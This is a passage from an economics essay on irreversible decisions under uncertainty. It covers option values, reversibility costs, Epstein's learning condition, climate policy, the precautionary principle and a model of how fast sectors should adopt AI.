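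Part of the margin above cost would remain without uncertainty. With a payout rate of 2 percent, the company should wait until the value is twice the cost even if volatility is zero, because each year it waits, it loses 2 percent of V but saves 4 percent interest on I. This part corresponds to the simple option value (SOV), the value of being able to act later when nothing is learned in between. When the interest and payout rates are equal, the whole margin comes from uncertainty.

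Greater uncertainty can raise a company's value while reducing its investment, because its options to invest become more valuable but it uses fewer of them. Pindyck thought this helped to explain how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and companies had become less sure about future prices. They paid more than ever for offshore leases and other land with oil, but spent less on developing it.

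Uncertainty about government policy can have the same effect as uncertainty about prices. A company that thinks the government may soon grant or withdraw a subsidy has a reason to wait. Pindyck concluded that a government may encourage more investment by being stable and credible than by cutting taxes or interest rates.

### How this relates to quasi-option value

Fisher argued that the Dixit-Pindyck option value was equivalent to quasi-option value (QOV), hoping this would let environmental economists use the much larger body of results on financial options. But the two values differ, and the valley from the two-period model shows why.

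If the planner had to choose now or never, she would develop and get 60. Being able to wait and learn raises this to 62, so the Dixit-Pindyck option value is 2. The QOV is 12, the difference between 62 and the 50 she would get by waiting without learning.

Fisher's proof goes wrong because he let a planner who does not expect to learn postpone development too, rather than limiting her to a choice between now and never. He then cancelled the first-period benefits from both sides of the comparison, which is valid only if she would wait whether or not she expects to learn. In the valley, she waits if she expects to learn but develops at once if she does not, so her immediate benefit of 10 does not cancel.

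Mensink and Requate corrected the argument in 2005 by showing that the Dixit-Pindyck option value is the QOV plus a "pure postponement value", the value of waiting without learning minus the value of acting at once. In the valley, the pure postponement value is 50 − 60 = −10, and adding it to the QOV of 12 gives the correct figure of 2. According to the *Finance Framework* paper, Fisher conceded the same year that the two option values are equal only in special cases.

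Their formula assumes that the decision-maker would wait if she expected to learn and would act at once if the choice were now or never. Traeger derived one that holds in every case. With DPOV for the Dixit-Pindyck option value, it is:

DPOV = QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0} − min{Vl(0) − V(1), 0}

Vl(0) is the value of waiting with learning and V(1) the value of acting now. The last term is zero when waiting is better. When acting now is better, it brings the total up to zero, because nobody has to use an option to wait. In the valley:

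DPOV = 12 + 6 − 16 − 0 = 2

If the immediate benefit of development is 15 instead of 10, the NPV is 21 and waiting is worth 3 less than developing. The formula gives a Dixit-Pindyck option value of 12 + 6 − 21 + 3 = 0, while the QOV is still 12. If there is no immediate benefit, it gives 12 + 6 − 6 = 12, equal to the QOV. If development brings a loss of 10 in the first period, the NPV is −4 and the Dixit-Pindyck option value is 18, more than the QOV. For the widget factory, the formula gives 227.3 + 545.5 − 600, or about 173, as before.

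The two option values lead to the same decision if the planner uses each one correctly. If she uses the Dixit-Pindyck option value, she waits when it is positive and otherwise follows the ordinary NPV rule. The *Finance Framework* paper recommends the Dixit-Pindyck option value because using the QOV without the SOV can lead to the wrong choice. It also points out that the QOV requires a fixed date for the later decision, which many environmental decisions lack.

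Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck option value is probably simpler to use as a decision rule. But if the planner knows only that this value is 2, she cannot tell that her case for waiting depends entirely on the research. She needs the separate QOV and SOV to see that.

### Whether companies invest this way

*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examines decisions about how much capacity to build at Canadian copper mines. It values the option to invest in capacity, using both expected values and financial option pricing, and tests whether the decisions fit the theory. The results reject the NPV rule, and the option model explains both the size and the timing of the investments well.

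Kellogg studied how oil companies in Texas changed their drilling when the expected volatility of the oil price changed. Drilling is a good test of the theory because a company cannot recover what it spends on a well but can usually delay drilling it. Kellogg compared the companies' behavior with a model of a company choosing when to drill, and found that they adjusted their drilling by about as much as was optimal in the model. He also found that a company that ignored changes in expected volatility would lose an economically significant amount.

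Kellogg measured expected volatility using the prices of traded options on oil futures, which reflect how much traders expect the oil price to move. This measure explained drilling better than estimates based on past price movements. That supports the theory, because the value of waiting depends on what may happen after the company commits.

Both studies concern commodities with public prices, where managers can see how uncertain the market is and can learn from many similar decisions. A company or government making a single unfamiliar decision has neither advantage, so it may not do as well. Even in commodity markets, companies that respond correctly to changes in volatility may still invest at the wrong time. Companies drilling for natural gas also respond to price volatility, but they tend to drill earlier than is optimal under the standard model, giving up a substantial part of the value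 of waiting.

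## Degrees of irreversibility

The actions discussed so far, such as developing the valley or building the widget factory, could not be undone at all. In practice, people can often undo an action if they pay enough, and the case for waiting weakens as the price of undoing it falls.

Suppose the planner can restore the valley in period 2, after the researchers report, at a cost of R. As before, development brings 10 at once and 50 in period 2, and the wild valley will be worth either 20, with probability 0.6, or 80, with probability 0.4. If it proves to be worth 20, she leaves it developed. If it proves to be worth 80, restoring it gives her 80 − R instead of 50, so she restores it if R is less than 30. Developing at once is then worth:

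V(1) = 10 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × max{50, 80 − R}

Waiting is still worth 62.

| Cost of restoration (R) | Value of developing now | Expected loss that waiting avoids | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 60 | 12 | 2 |
| 25 | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 64 | 8 | −2 |
| 10 | 68 | 4 | −6 |
| 0 | 72 | 0 | −10 |

By waiting, the planner avoids a 40 percent chance of having to pay for restoration or, if restoration costs more than 30, live with the mistake. If R is the cost of restoration, the expected loss she avoids is 0.4 × R, which is zero when restoration is free and never more than 12. Waiting also means giving up the immediate benefit of 10, so she should wait only if restoration costs more than 25.

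The quasi-option value (QOV) is still 12 in every row, but when she can restore the valley, the research is also useful after development. If restoration costs 10, the research is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 after development, so only the difference, 12 − 8 = 4, counts in favor of waiting.

### A call and a put

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) generalizes this calculation. A company in the model can buy equipment now, buy more later at a higher price, or sell some later at a lower price. The ability to buy later is a call option, like the option to build the widget factory. The ability to sell later is a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price.

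A company that buys a machine today gives up the call on that machine but gains a put, because it can now sell the machine if business is bad. The lost call is a reason to hold back and the new put is a reason to go ahead. The company should act now if:

NPV > call − put

The net present value (NPV) here is the ordinary one, which assumes that the company will neither buy nor sell later.

In the valley, the NPV of development is 16. The call is worth 18, because a planner who waits has a 60 percent chance of gaining 30 by developing later. If restoration is impossible, the put is worth nothing and she should wait. If restoration costs 10, the put is worth 8, and she should develop at once because 16 is more than 18 − 8.

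Irreversibility alone is therefore not a reason to wait. Abel and colleagues point out that irreversibility removes the put, but the reason to wait comes from the call, which exists only if the company can still act later. Scarce land, limited permits or new rivals can make acting later expensive or impossible. If developing the valley in period 2 costs an extra 10, the call's value falls to 12 and the planner should develop at once, even if she can never restore the valley. If she cannot develop later, the call is worth nothing and the ordinary NPV rule is correct.

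The put also changes the effect of uncertainty. Suppose the wild valley will be worth 10 or 95 instead of 20 or 80, with the same probabilities. The call rises from 18 to 24. If restoration is impossible, nothing offsets that increase. If restoration costs 10, the put also rises, from 8 to 14, and the two increases cancel out. Abel and colleagues conclude that the overall effect of uncertainty on investment is ambiguous when a company has both options.

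Abel and colleagues also extend Bernanke's bad news principle to companies that can sell. Once news is bad enough that such a company would sell, it doesn't matter how much worse the news is. They call their version the "Goldilocks principle", because the only news that affects the decision is neither "too hot" nor "too cold". Suppose the valley may prove to be worth 800 instead of 80. If restoration is impossible, waiting is worth 350 and developing only 60. If restoration costs 10, developing at once is still better by 6, the same margin as before, because she will have the wild valley in period 2 either way.

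### Why temporary shocks leave lasting effects

Dixit's 1989 paper *Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes a company that pays a fixed cost to enter a market and running costs while it operates. If it leaves, it doesn't recover the entry cost and has to pay again to return.

Suppose entering a market costs 400, operating in it costs 100 a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A company that expected today's conditions to last would enter if its revenue exceeded 140 a year, enough to cover the operating costs and the interest on 400. After entering, it would leave only if revenue fell below 100, because leaving would not recover the 400. When revenue is between 100 and 140, companies neither enter nor leave.

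Uncertainty widens this range. A company outside the market waits for revenue above 140 before entering, because revenue may fall again. A company already in the market accepts some losses, because revenue may recover and returning would cost another 400. If revenue rises from 120 by enough to attract new companies and then falls back to 120, the newcomers stay. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that a temporary change has a lasting effect because reversing the response to it is expensive.

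Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, used a related model to study how the range depends on the share of its money that a company gets back when it closes. In their numerical example, a factory costs $1 million, makes 10 million units a year and has no running costs. The interest rate is 10 percent and the price of the product has a volatility of about 28 percent. Their equations give these prices for opening and closing the factory, in cents per unit:

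| Share of cost recovered on closing | Open when the price reaches | Close when the price falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 87% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0% | 1.4 | never |

If the company can recover its full investment, it has nothing at risk, so it operates whenever its revenue covers the interest on $1 million, and uncertainty makes no difference. A loss of only 2 percent opens a wide gap between the two prices. The price moves constantly, so a company that opened and closed every time it crossed 1 cent would pay that 2 percent repeatedly. Davis and Cairns conclude that slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones and nothing in common with completely reversible ones, which they call a fiction.

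That conclusion applies best to decisions that people can reverse many times. The planner acts once and restores the valley at most once, so a small restoration cost affects her choice only slightly. Running costs also matter. Davis and Cairns note that the two prices change much less with reversibility in an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book where the company has such costs.

### Four questions about reversal

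When restoring the valley costs 10, the put is worth 8 only if restoration is immediate, complete and certain. How reversible a real action is depends on what reversal costs, how long it takes, how much is permanently lost, and who has the power to carry it out.

How reversible an action is depends on what reversing it would cost at the time someone wants to do so. A steel company wants to sell a mill when demand for steel is low, and nobody will then pay close to its replacement cost. But the company can still sell its office furniture to businesses in other industries. Reversal can also become more expensive with time. In *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, Dixit and Pindyck (1997) model a company whose equipment loses resale value as it becomes obsolete, so an investment the company can largely undo this year may be almost irreversible ten years later.

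Delay or permanent loss can make the put worthless even when restoration costs little. If restoring the valley takes a quarter of period 2, the planner loses 20 of the 80 while she waits and pays 10 for the work. She is left with 50, no more than the developed valley would have given her. The result is the same if the work is immediate but a quarter of the valley's value never returns.

The person who takes an action may not be the one who can reverse it. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the next planner will agree to restore the valley, the value of the put falls from 8 to 1.6. The NPV of 16 is then less than 18 − 1.6, and today's planner should wait. When the stakes are high, even a small doubt is enough to justify waiting. For example, if the valley may prove to be worth 800, a one-in-twenty chance that it will not be restored is enough.

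A felled forest can grow back. Replanting may be cheap, and the owner usually has the power to order it. But an old forest takes centuries to return, and at a discount rate of 4 percent, a benefit that returns in 100 years counts for about 2 percent of the same benefit today. Parts of the forest may never return. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) cites Korup, an African forest that two economists described as 60 million years old and whose loss they considered final. Cutting down trees can be reversible for a timber company but irreversible for people who value the species that lived there.

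When a firm goes bankrupt, creditors can sell its equipment, but how much they get depends on who else can use it. Davis and Cairns cite one estimate that American manufacturers can recover 87 percent of what they invest, and another, from a study of aerospace plant closings, of only 28 percent. Neither figure covers the firm's workforce or its relationships with suppliers and customers, which a buyer of the machines can't restore. The owners also lose the power to reverse the process, because a court and the creditors now control the firm. Bankruptcy is much easier to reverse if the firm keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts than if the creditors break it up.

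Publishing a secret is almost completely irreversible. A website may take a document down within an hour, but everyone who has copied it would also have to delete it, and they cannot prove that they have. Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that even when people can do something to repair a loss, outsiders may never know whether it is enough. The consequences can still be reversible if the secret can be replaced, as when a bank replaces a leaked password in minutes. A manufacturer cannot replace a leaked formula that its competitors have already learned to use.

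A law can be hard to reverse even though the legislature that passed it can usually repeal it with an ordinary vote. Repeal does not return the money that companies have spent on complying, and anyone who benefits from the law has a reason to defend it. In a 1989 case about a construction project in a pristine area, Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, observed that officials are less likely to destroy a nearly completed project than one they have just started. He suggested that people are psychologically reluctant to tear down what they have built. Another explanation, from Dixit's model, is that it can be reasonable to continue with something once the money is spent, even if nobody would start it today. For the same reason, a law passed during a temporary crisis can become permanent.

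### If time passes, is everything irreversible?

Every action is irreversible in one sense, because lost time cannot be recovered. In Sunstein's example, someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working can never have that afternoon back. If the government delays oil drilling in Alaska for five years, people cannot have the oil at the time they would otherwise have had it. If it builds a highway in May and removes it later, how the land was used in May cannot be changed. Whether an action counts as irreversible therefore depends on how it is described, and every action is irreversible under a narrow enough description.

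Sunstein replies that people who worry about irreversible harm to the environment mean, more specifically, a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but the loss is not serious enough to justify special precautions.

This answers the objection, but it leaves irreversibility as little more than one reason why some harms are worse than others. Sunstein therefore separates two ideas that make it distinctive, option value and the loss of something unique that money cannot replace, such as a species. He argues that counting such a loss as just another cost misses why people care about it. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, since people accept limits on what they will spend to protect them.

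The two ideas can apply separately. A company that builds a specialized factory gives up an option but destroys nothing unique. The extinction of a species would be a unique loss even if nobody expected to learn more about the species, so someone can oppose an action on that ground without showing that better information is coming.

The two-period model already includes lost time as the immediate benefit that the planner gives up by waiting. Unlike waiting, developing the valley also makes a later choice more expensive or impossible.

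### What a rule about "reversible actions" would have to define

If a law let officials take only reversible actions in an emergency, they would need to know which actions counted as reversible. Existing law offers little help with the definition. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, but it does not forbid the action. An agency that is unsure whether a commitment is irreversible can therefore discuss it and go ahead.

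The law would first have to specify what officials must be able to restore, and for whom. An order that shuts a factory for six months is reversible if the test is whether the factory can reopen, but not if the test is whether the workers can get back their jobs and lost wages. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asks whether each only describes a change or also evaluates it. If the law used the word in an evaluative sense, it would also have to specify who decides which losses matter.

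A test of reversibility would need to set limits on the cost of reversal, the time it takes and the loss that remains. It would also have to specify who has the authority and money to reverse the action, and when officials must check that reversal is still possible. A measure that passes the test on the first day may fail it a year later, after equipment has become obsolete and staff have left.

The law would also have to cover cases where holding back does irreversible harm. Some federal appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, which made it easier to get a court order stopping a project. Those courts made an exception when the order itself would do irreparable harm, for example by blocking a road that loggers needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms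 on both sides, although it said money can rarely make up for environmental damage.

No single limit on the cost of reversal would be right in every case. The planner should wait if restoration costs more than 25, but that threshold would fall to 10 if the immediate benefit of development were 4 instead of 10. A fixed limit is easy to apply, but it will sometimes forbid actions worth taking and allow others that should be postponed. If the law instead lets officials weigh the cost of reversal against the cost of delay, they keep much of the discretion that the word "reversible" was supposed to limit.

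## When expecting to learn more does not favour holding back

In the two-period model, the prospect of learning makes the planner more reluctant to develop the valley because development affects her later position only by removing a choice. Many irreversible actions also affect later welfare directly. A person who spends her savings is poorer afterward whatever she learns, and a country that burns coal adds to a stock of gas that warms the planet for centuries. When an action has such direct effects and people can choose how much of it to do, the prospect of better information can be a reason to do more of it now.

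### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, derives a general test. A decision-maker chooses an amount x₁ now, receives a report, revises her beliefs and then chooses x₂. The report arrives whatever she does. Epstein compares two sources of reports, one of which is more informative in the sense that everyone who relies on it, whatever their aims, does at least as well as they would with the other.

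Let π stand for her beliefs after the report, a list of the probabilities πᵢ that she gives to each possible state of the world zᵢ. The best she can then expect is:

J(x₁, π) = max over x₂ of Σ πᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ)

U is her utility, and x₁ may limit her choice of x₂. The test concerns J′, the slope of J, which is how much an extra unit of x₁ adds to her expected utility if she ends up with beliefs π.

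- If J′ is convex in π, better information makes the best x₁ larger or leaves it unchanged.
- If J′ is concave in π, better information makes the best x₁ smaller or leaves it unchanged.
- If J′ is neither, some improvements in information raise the best x₁ and others lower it.

More informative reports move the decision-maker's beliefs further from where they started. The value of an extra unit of x₁ is a convex function of those beliefs, so spreading them out raises its average.

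Epstein applied the test to a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. Here x₁ is the farmland she leaves intact. Suppose an acre is equally likely to be worth 20 more as a farm than as a road or 20 less. Without a report, leaving an extra acre intact adds no expected value, because she expects the two uses to be equally good. With a fully informative report, she keeps the farm if it is worth more and paves it otherwise, so the acre adds 10 on average. J′ is convex, so she should pave less today if she expects a report than if she doesn't.

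Expecting to learn more does not always favour saving. In Epstein's example, a person divides her wealth over three periods. Her savings earn a known return at first and an uncertain one later, and she learns more about the uncertain return before she decides how much to keep invested. She cannot recover money she has spent, so saving is the flexible choice. Better information gives her a reason to save more, because she can take advantage of a high return. It also makes her better off on average, which is a reason to spend more today.

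The outcome depends on her relative risk aversion, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when her spending rises by 1 percent. If it is below 1, the prospect of better information makes her save more. If it is above 1, the same prospect makes her save less and spend more, and the spending is irreversible. At exactly 1, it has no effect on her first choice.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, showed that the 1974 result extends to choices about how much to do if each period's benefits depend only on that period's land use. Even then, the result can fail if the planner can reverse the action at a cost.

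Suppose an acre is equally likely to be worth 20 more wild than developed or the same either way, and restoring it after development costs 10. If the planner develops it and learns nothing more, she expects to lose 10 whether or not she restores it. If she will learn which value is right before deciding whether to restore it, she expects to lose only 5, because she will restore it only if it is worth more wild. The information has no value if she leaves the acre wild, since she would keep it wild whatever she learned. The prospect of learning therefore strengthens the case for developing now. Mäler suggested that this effect might explain why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty calls for deeper cuts in greenhouse gases.

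In 1984 Freixas and Laffont found another way for the effect to fail. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), Freixas and Laffont showed that, with separate benefits in each period, the effect holds if the planner's total expected benefit is strictly quasi-concave in her first choice, which roughly means that it has a single peak. They also gave an example with several peaks in which the effect fails.

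A smaller example shows how this can happen. A planner can keep one, two or three plots wild, and can develop any of them later. Two futures are equally likely. In the first, each wild plot will be worth 20. In the second, one wild plot will be worth 40 because it suits a rare plant, three together will be worth 40 because they suit a rare animal, and two will suit neither. Keeping the second plot costs 2 today, and keeping the third costs another 15.

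If she will learn nothing, she should keep all three plots, which are worth 33 after costs, compared with 28 for two and 30 for one. If she will learn which state is true, keeping two is worth 38 and keeping three is still worth 33, so she should develop one today. Keeping three is a good compromise if she has to choose without knowing the state, but she doesn't need that compromise if the report will tell her. However, benefits rarely fall and then rise again, and Narain and colleagues doubt that such cases matter in practice.

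### Climate policy: irreversibility on both sides

In the 1990s economists tested these ideas on climate change, where both emitting and cutting emissions are partly irreversible. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years. But a company that buys equipment to reduce its emissions usually cannot recover the money. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, notes that a country may want to emit less now in case the damage proves severe, but may also want to invest less in pollution control in case it proves mild.

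In a numerical model that Kolstad published the same year, the best level of investment in abatement fell when the money was unrecoverable but did not rise when emissions were irreversible, according to Narain and Fisher.

A limit affects today's choice only if someone may later want to go past it. Suppose a country would want to emit a total of 100 units over two periods if the damage is mild and 60 if it is severe. If it emits 40 now and the damage proves severe, it can still emit 20 more. It would need to take gas back out of the air only if it had already emitted more than 60. Abatement equipment, by contrast, loses its purpose if the damage proves mild. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) thought it rather unlikely that anyone would want negative emissions.

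Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot determine whether the prospect of learning justifies lower or higher emissions now. Past emissions do harm in later periods and also limit later choices. Ulph and Ulph found a different condition under which the prospect of learning justifies lower emissions, but only in a two-period model. Narain and Fisher report that this result did not hold in their simulations with many periods, where emissions were higher with learning than without.

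Narain and Fisher argued that such findings depended partly on definitions. Kolstad had treated equipment as irreversible if it wore out slowly, but durable equipment may still be easy to repurpose. Narain and Fisher instead called equipment irreversible if its owner could not convert it back into something people can consume. Kolstad and the Ulphs had called the stock of gas irreversible if emissions could not be negative, even if the gas decayed naturally. Narain and Fisher also required it to decay very slowly. They also assumed that a catastrophe became more likely as the stock of gas grew, so cutting emissions reduced the risk.

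With these changes, the irreversibility of the gas outweighed that of the equipment. When emissions did not affect the chance of a catastrophe, sunk equipment raised consumption by less than 1 percent in the simulations, while a longer-lasting gas reduced it. When they did affect that chance, sunk equipment made no difference and a longer-lasting gas reduced consumption by more.

This is good evidence that the earlier conclusion was fragile, but weaker evidence about the value of learning. Narain and Fisher made the gas less reversible by lowering the share that decays in each period from 50 percent to 30 percent. A gas that lasts longer does more harm per ton even if nobody learns, and the change also reduced consumption in their simulations without learning. Part of the case for cutting emissions is therefore ordinary damage rather than option value.

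Their model also has an exception in which the best response to a longer-lasting gas may be to consume more today. This can happen if the gas makes a catastrophe much more likely, because people may not have a future to save for. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, likewise found no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment is small, because the two irreversibilities have opposing effects.

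### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues asked when better future science justifies earlier prevention. In their model, society uses a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on total use. Researchers report on the good's toxicity before society decides how much more to use. For any given total, using more today means using less later. The loss from using the good today therefore depends on how much people will value an extra unit of consumption later, which is v′(c), the slope of their utility function v.

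Better information affects that value in two ways. It makes people better off on average, so an extra unit later matters less. It also leads them to take larger risks after a reassuring report, so they have more reason to keep something in reserve. Two measures determine the balance:

Absolute risk aversion: A(c) = −v″(c)/v′(c)

Absolute prudence: P(c) = −v‴(c)/v″(c)

Risk aversion is how strongly people dislike a gamble, and prudence is how strongly a future risk makes them save. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces use of the good today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion (P ≥ 2A).

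The square-root function v = 2√c meets the condition. Its first three derivatives are c^(−1/2), −½c^(−3/2) and ¾c^(−5/2), so A = 1/(2c) and P = 3/(2c), which is greater than 2A = 1/c. The function v = −1/c fails the condition. Its first three derivatives are c^(−2), −2c^(−3) and 6c^(−4), so A = 2/c and P = 3/c, which is less than 2A = 4/c.

To see the effect on decisions, suppose society will have 100 units to consume later. Each unit of exposure to the good adds 1 if the good is harmless and subtracts 1 if it is toxic. The chance that it is harmless is now 75 percent, and research would change it to 60 or 90 percent, with equal odds. The table shows the expected value of an extra unit of later consumption, scaled to equal 1 if society avoids all exposure.

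| Utility function | 2A | P | Value of an extra unit later, no research | Value with research | Use of the good today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√c | 1/c | 1.5/c | 1.12 | 1.15 | Lower |
| ln c | 2/c | 2/c | 1.00 | 1.00 | Unchanged |
| −1/c | 4/c | 3/c | 0.93 | 0.89 | Higher |

With the square-root function, society risks almost 98 of its 100 units after a 90 percent report. It would be nearly destitute if the good then proved toxic, so it wants to hold more back today. With the function −1/c, it risks only 50 units, and the higher average consumption matters more than the added risk.

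All three functions belong to the hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA) family. Outside that family, P ≥ 2A is enough only for small risks or for risks with two possible outcomes. It is unclear whether real preferences meet the condition. For functions like those in the table, it requires relative risk aversion of no more than 1, and Gollier and colleagues report that estimates range from 0.1 to 100. They also note that many climate models used the logarithmic function, for which learning has no effect unless irreversibility limits later choices. This may partly explain why learning hardly mattered in those models.

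The table leaves out irreversibility. If society cannot remove what has already accumulated, it has a further reason to use less today. When P ≥ 2A, the two reasons reinforce each other. In one simulation with a square-root function, better information cut today's use from 10 to less than 2. When relative risk aversion was 2, the two reasons worked against each other. Slightly better information then reduced today's use at one level of knowledge and raised it at another.

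Narain and colleagues replied that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so conditions derived from it are also only sufficient. Finding that P is less than 2A therefore does not show that the irreversibility effect fails. They made the same objection to Freixas and Laffont, and altered the example those two had used so that the effect held even though there were still several peaks.

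The objection is right when J′ is neither convex nor concave, because the direction of the effect then depends on the particular report. It is less persuasive for a function like −1/c without the limit on removal, because J′ is then convex and, by Epstein's theorem, better information will not reduce today's use. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible improvement in information, and a general rule of precaution would need such a guarantee.

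Their second argument is that economists have sometimes misidentified the flexible choice. Epstein described a company that chooses its machinery now and its workforce later, and found that better information could lead it to buy either more or fewer machines. Narain and colleagues point out that if workers can easily substitute for machines, a small stock of machines is flexible because the company can expand by hiring. If they can't, a large stock is more flexible because it allows a wider range of output. By that definition, better information leads the company toward the more flexible choice in both cases.

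Narain and colleagues accept that the irreversibility effect can fail in Epstein's savings example, but attribute this to people's reluctance to shift consumption between periods, not to their risk aversion. Most models use one number for both. When they separated the two in simulations, the effect failed only when people were reluctant to shift consumption, whatever their risk aversion. The abstract of the published version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, still reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized but fails when this reluctance is strong. A cost-benefit analyst who simply adds up discounted benefits assumes no such reluctance, so this failure does not arise.

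### When nobody can assign probabilities

All these results assume that the decision-maker can assign a probability to each outcome. Under deep uncertainty, she cannot do this, or experts disagree so widely that no single probability is defensible.

Officials who disagree widely about how likely an AI model is to be dangerous can sometimes still agree to wait. The government in the opening example put the chance that its model was dangerous at 60 percent, but with the same gains and losses, waiting a month for the test is the best choice at any probability between 10 and 90 percent.

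In the valley, disagreement matters more. Developing at once is worth 60. Waiting for the research is worth 50 if the wild valley proves to be worth 20, and 80 if it proves to be worth 80. Without probabilities, the planner cannot average the two, so she needs another rule, and the choice of rule decides the outcome:

- If she picks the action with the best worst case, she develops, because 60 is more than 50.
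- If she picks the action with the smallest possible regret, she waits. Waiting can leave her at most 10 worse off than the best choice would have, while developing can leave her 20 worse off.

Here a worst-case rule favors the irreversible action, despite sounding cautious, because the result of developing is certain. The rule also gives the research no value, because the worst outcome of waiting is 50 whether or not the planner learns anything. A quasi-option value (QOV) calculated from worst cases would therefore be zero.

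Economists also model ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* (Strzalecki, 2013) shows that in such models, people's attitude to unknown odds is closely tied to their preference about when uncertainty ends. A person in one of these models may want early news even if it changes no decision. An analyst who uses such a model to value a delay has to separate that preference from the benefit of deciding better, because QOV measures only the latter.

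The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to guide policy without firm probabilities. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A French law of 1995 has a similar rule limited to measures "at an acceptable cost". Gollier and colleagues call the principle "devoid of practical content" but think it can still provide a basis for regulation.

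As worded at Rio, the precautionary principle rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. Officials still have to choose a measure and judge whether it is cost-effective, which is hard without some idea of how likely the damage is. The principle also offers no guidance when the measure itself could do serious or irreversible harm. Deep uncertainty makes this problem worse, because someone can describe a disaster that follows from taking the measure and another that follows from not taking it, and nobody can show which is more likely.

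Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, treat the precautionary principle as an efficient guideline only under certain conditions. They also explain why competitive markets, or countries that share a global pollution problem, are unlikely to adopt precautionary policies on their own. A government may therefore have to require precaution where it is justified.

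### What each choice makes irreversible

Before claiming an option value for any choice, an analyst should list what becomes irreversible under every choice, including doing nothing. For climate policy, the list might look like this:

| Choice today | What people could not undo | News that would make them regret it | When irreversibility would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions sharply | Spending on abatement equipment | The damage is mild | As soon as the news arrives, if the equipment has no other use |
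| Carry on as before | Gas that stays in the atmosphere, new power plants that burn fossil fuels, and any catastrophe the gas causes | The damage is severe | If people then want to remove gas or close plants early, or if a catastrophe comes before they can act |

Companies keep building power plants even when nothing is done about emissions. In a 1995 report that Gollier and colleagues quote, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change warned that rapid cuts might make companies scrap existing equipment too early, and that delay might force them to do the same with equipment built in the meantime.

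An irreversible effect counts toward option value only if new information could arrive in time and would make people want to undo their decision. Harm that will occur regardless of what people learn counts as ordinary harm. The analyst can then compare the options that each choice would close, instead of counting only those that one side wants to protect.

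## How information arrives, and what rivals do

A planner who preserves the valley can count on the researchers to report by period 2, and nobody else can develop the valley in the meantime. Neither assumption reliably holds for AI. Some facts about an AI model emerge only when people use it, and a company or country that holds back may lose its lead to one that does not.

### Learning by waiting

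Information sometimes arrives just as time passes, which economists call learning by waiting. In learning by doing, people have to use a technology to find out what it does. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied how fast society should adopt AI if people learn about it by waiting.

In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster does damage in every sector that has switched, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools may be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

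A sector should switch once:

extra output today > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The left side grows as the new technology improves. The right side depends on μ, which falls with every year that passes without a disaster:

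dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology would be stuck. After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
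|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and then speeds up. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Adoption of the faster technology is slightly ahead at first because it overtakes the old technology sooner. It then falls behind because the damage it could do grows with its capability, and because its future gains are so large that starting a few years late makes little difference to their total value.

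These dates depend heavily on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If that took 2 years on average instead of 20, a decade with no sign of one would be strong evidence of safety, and the slower technology should reach every sector in about 12 years.

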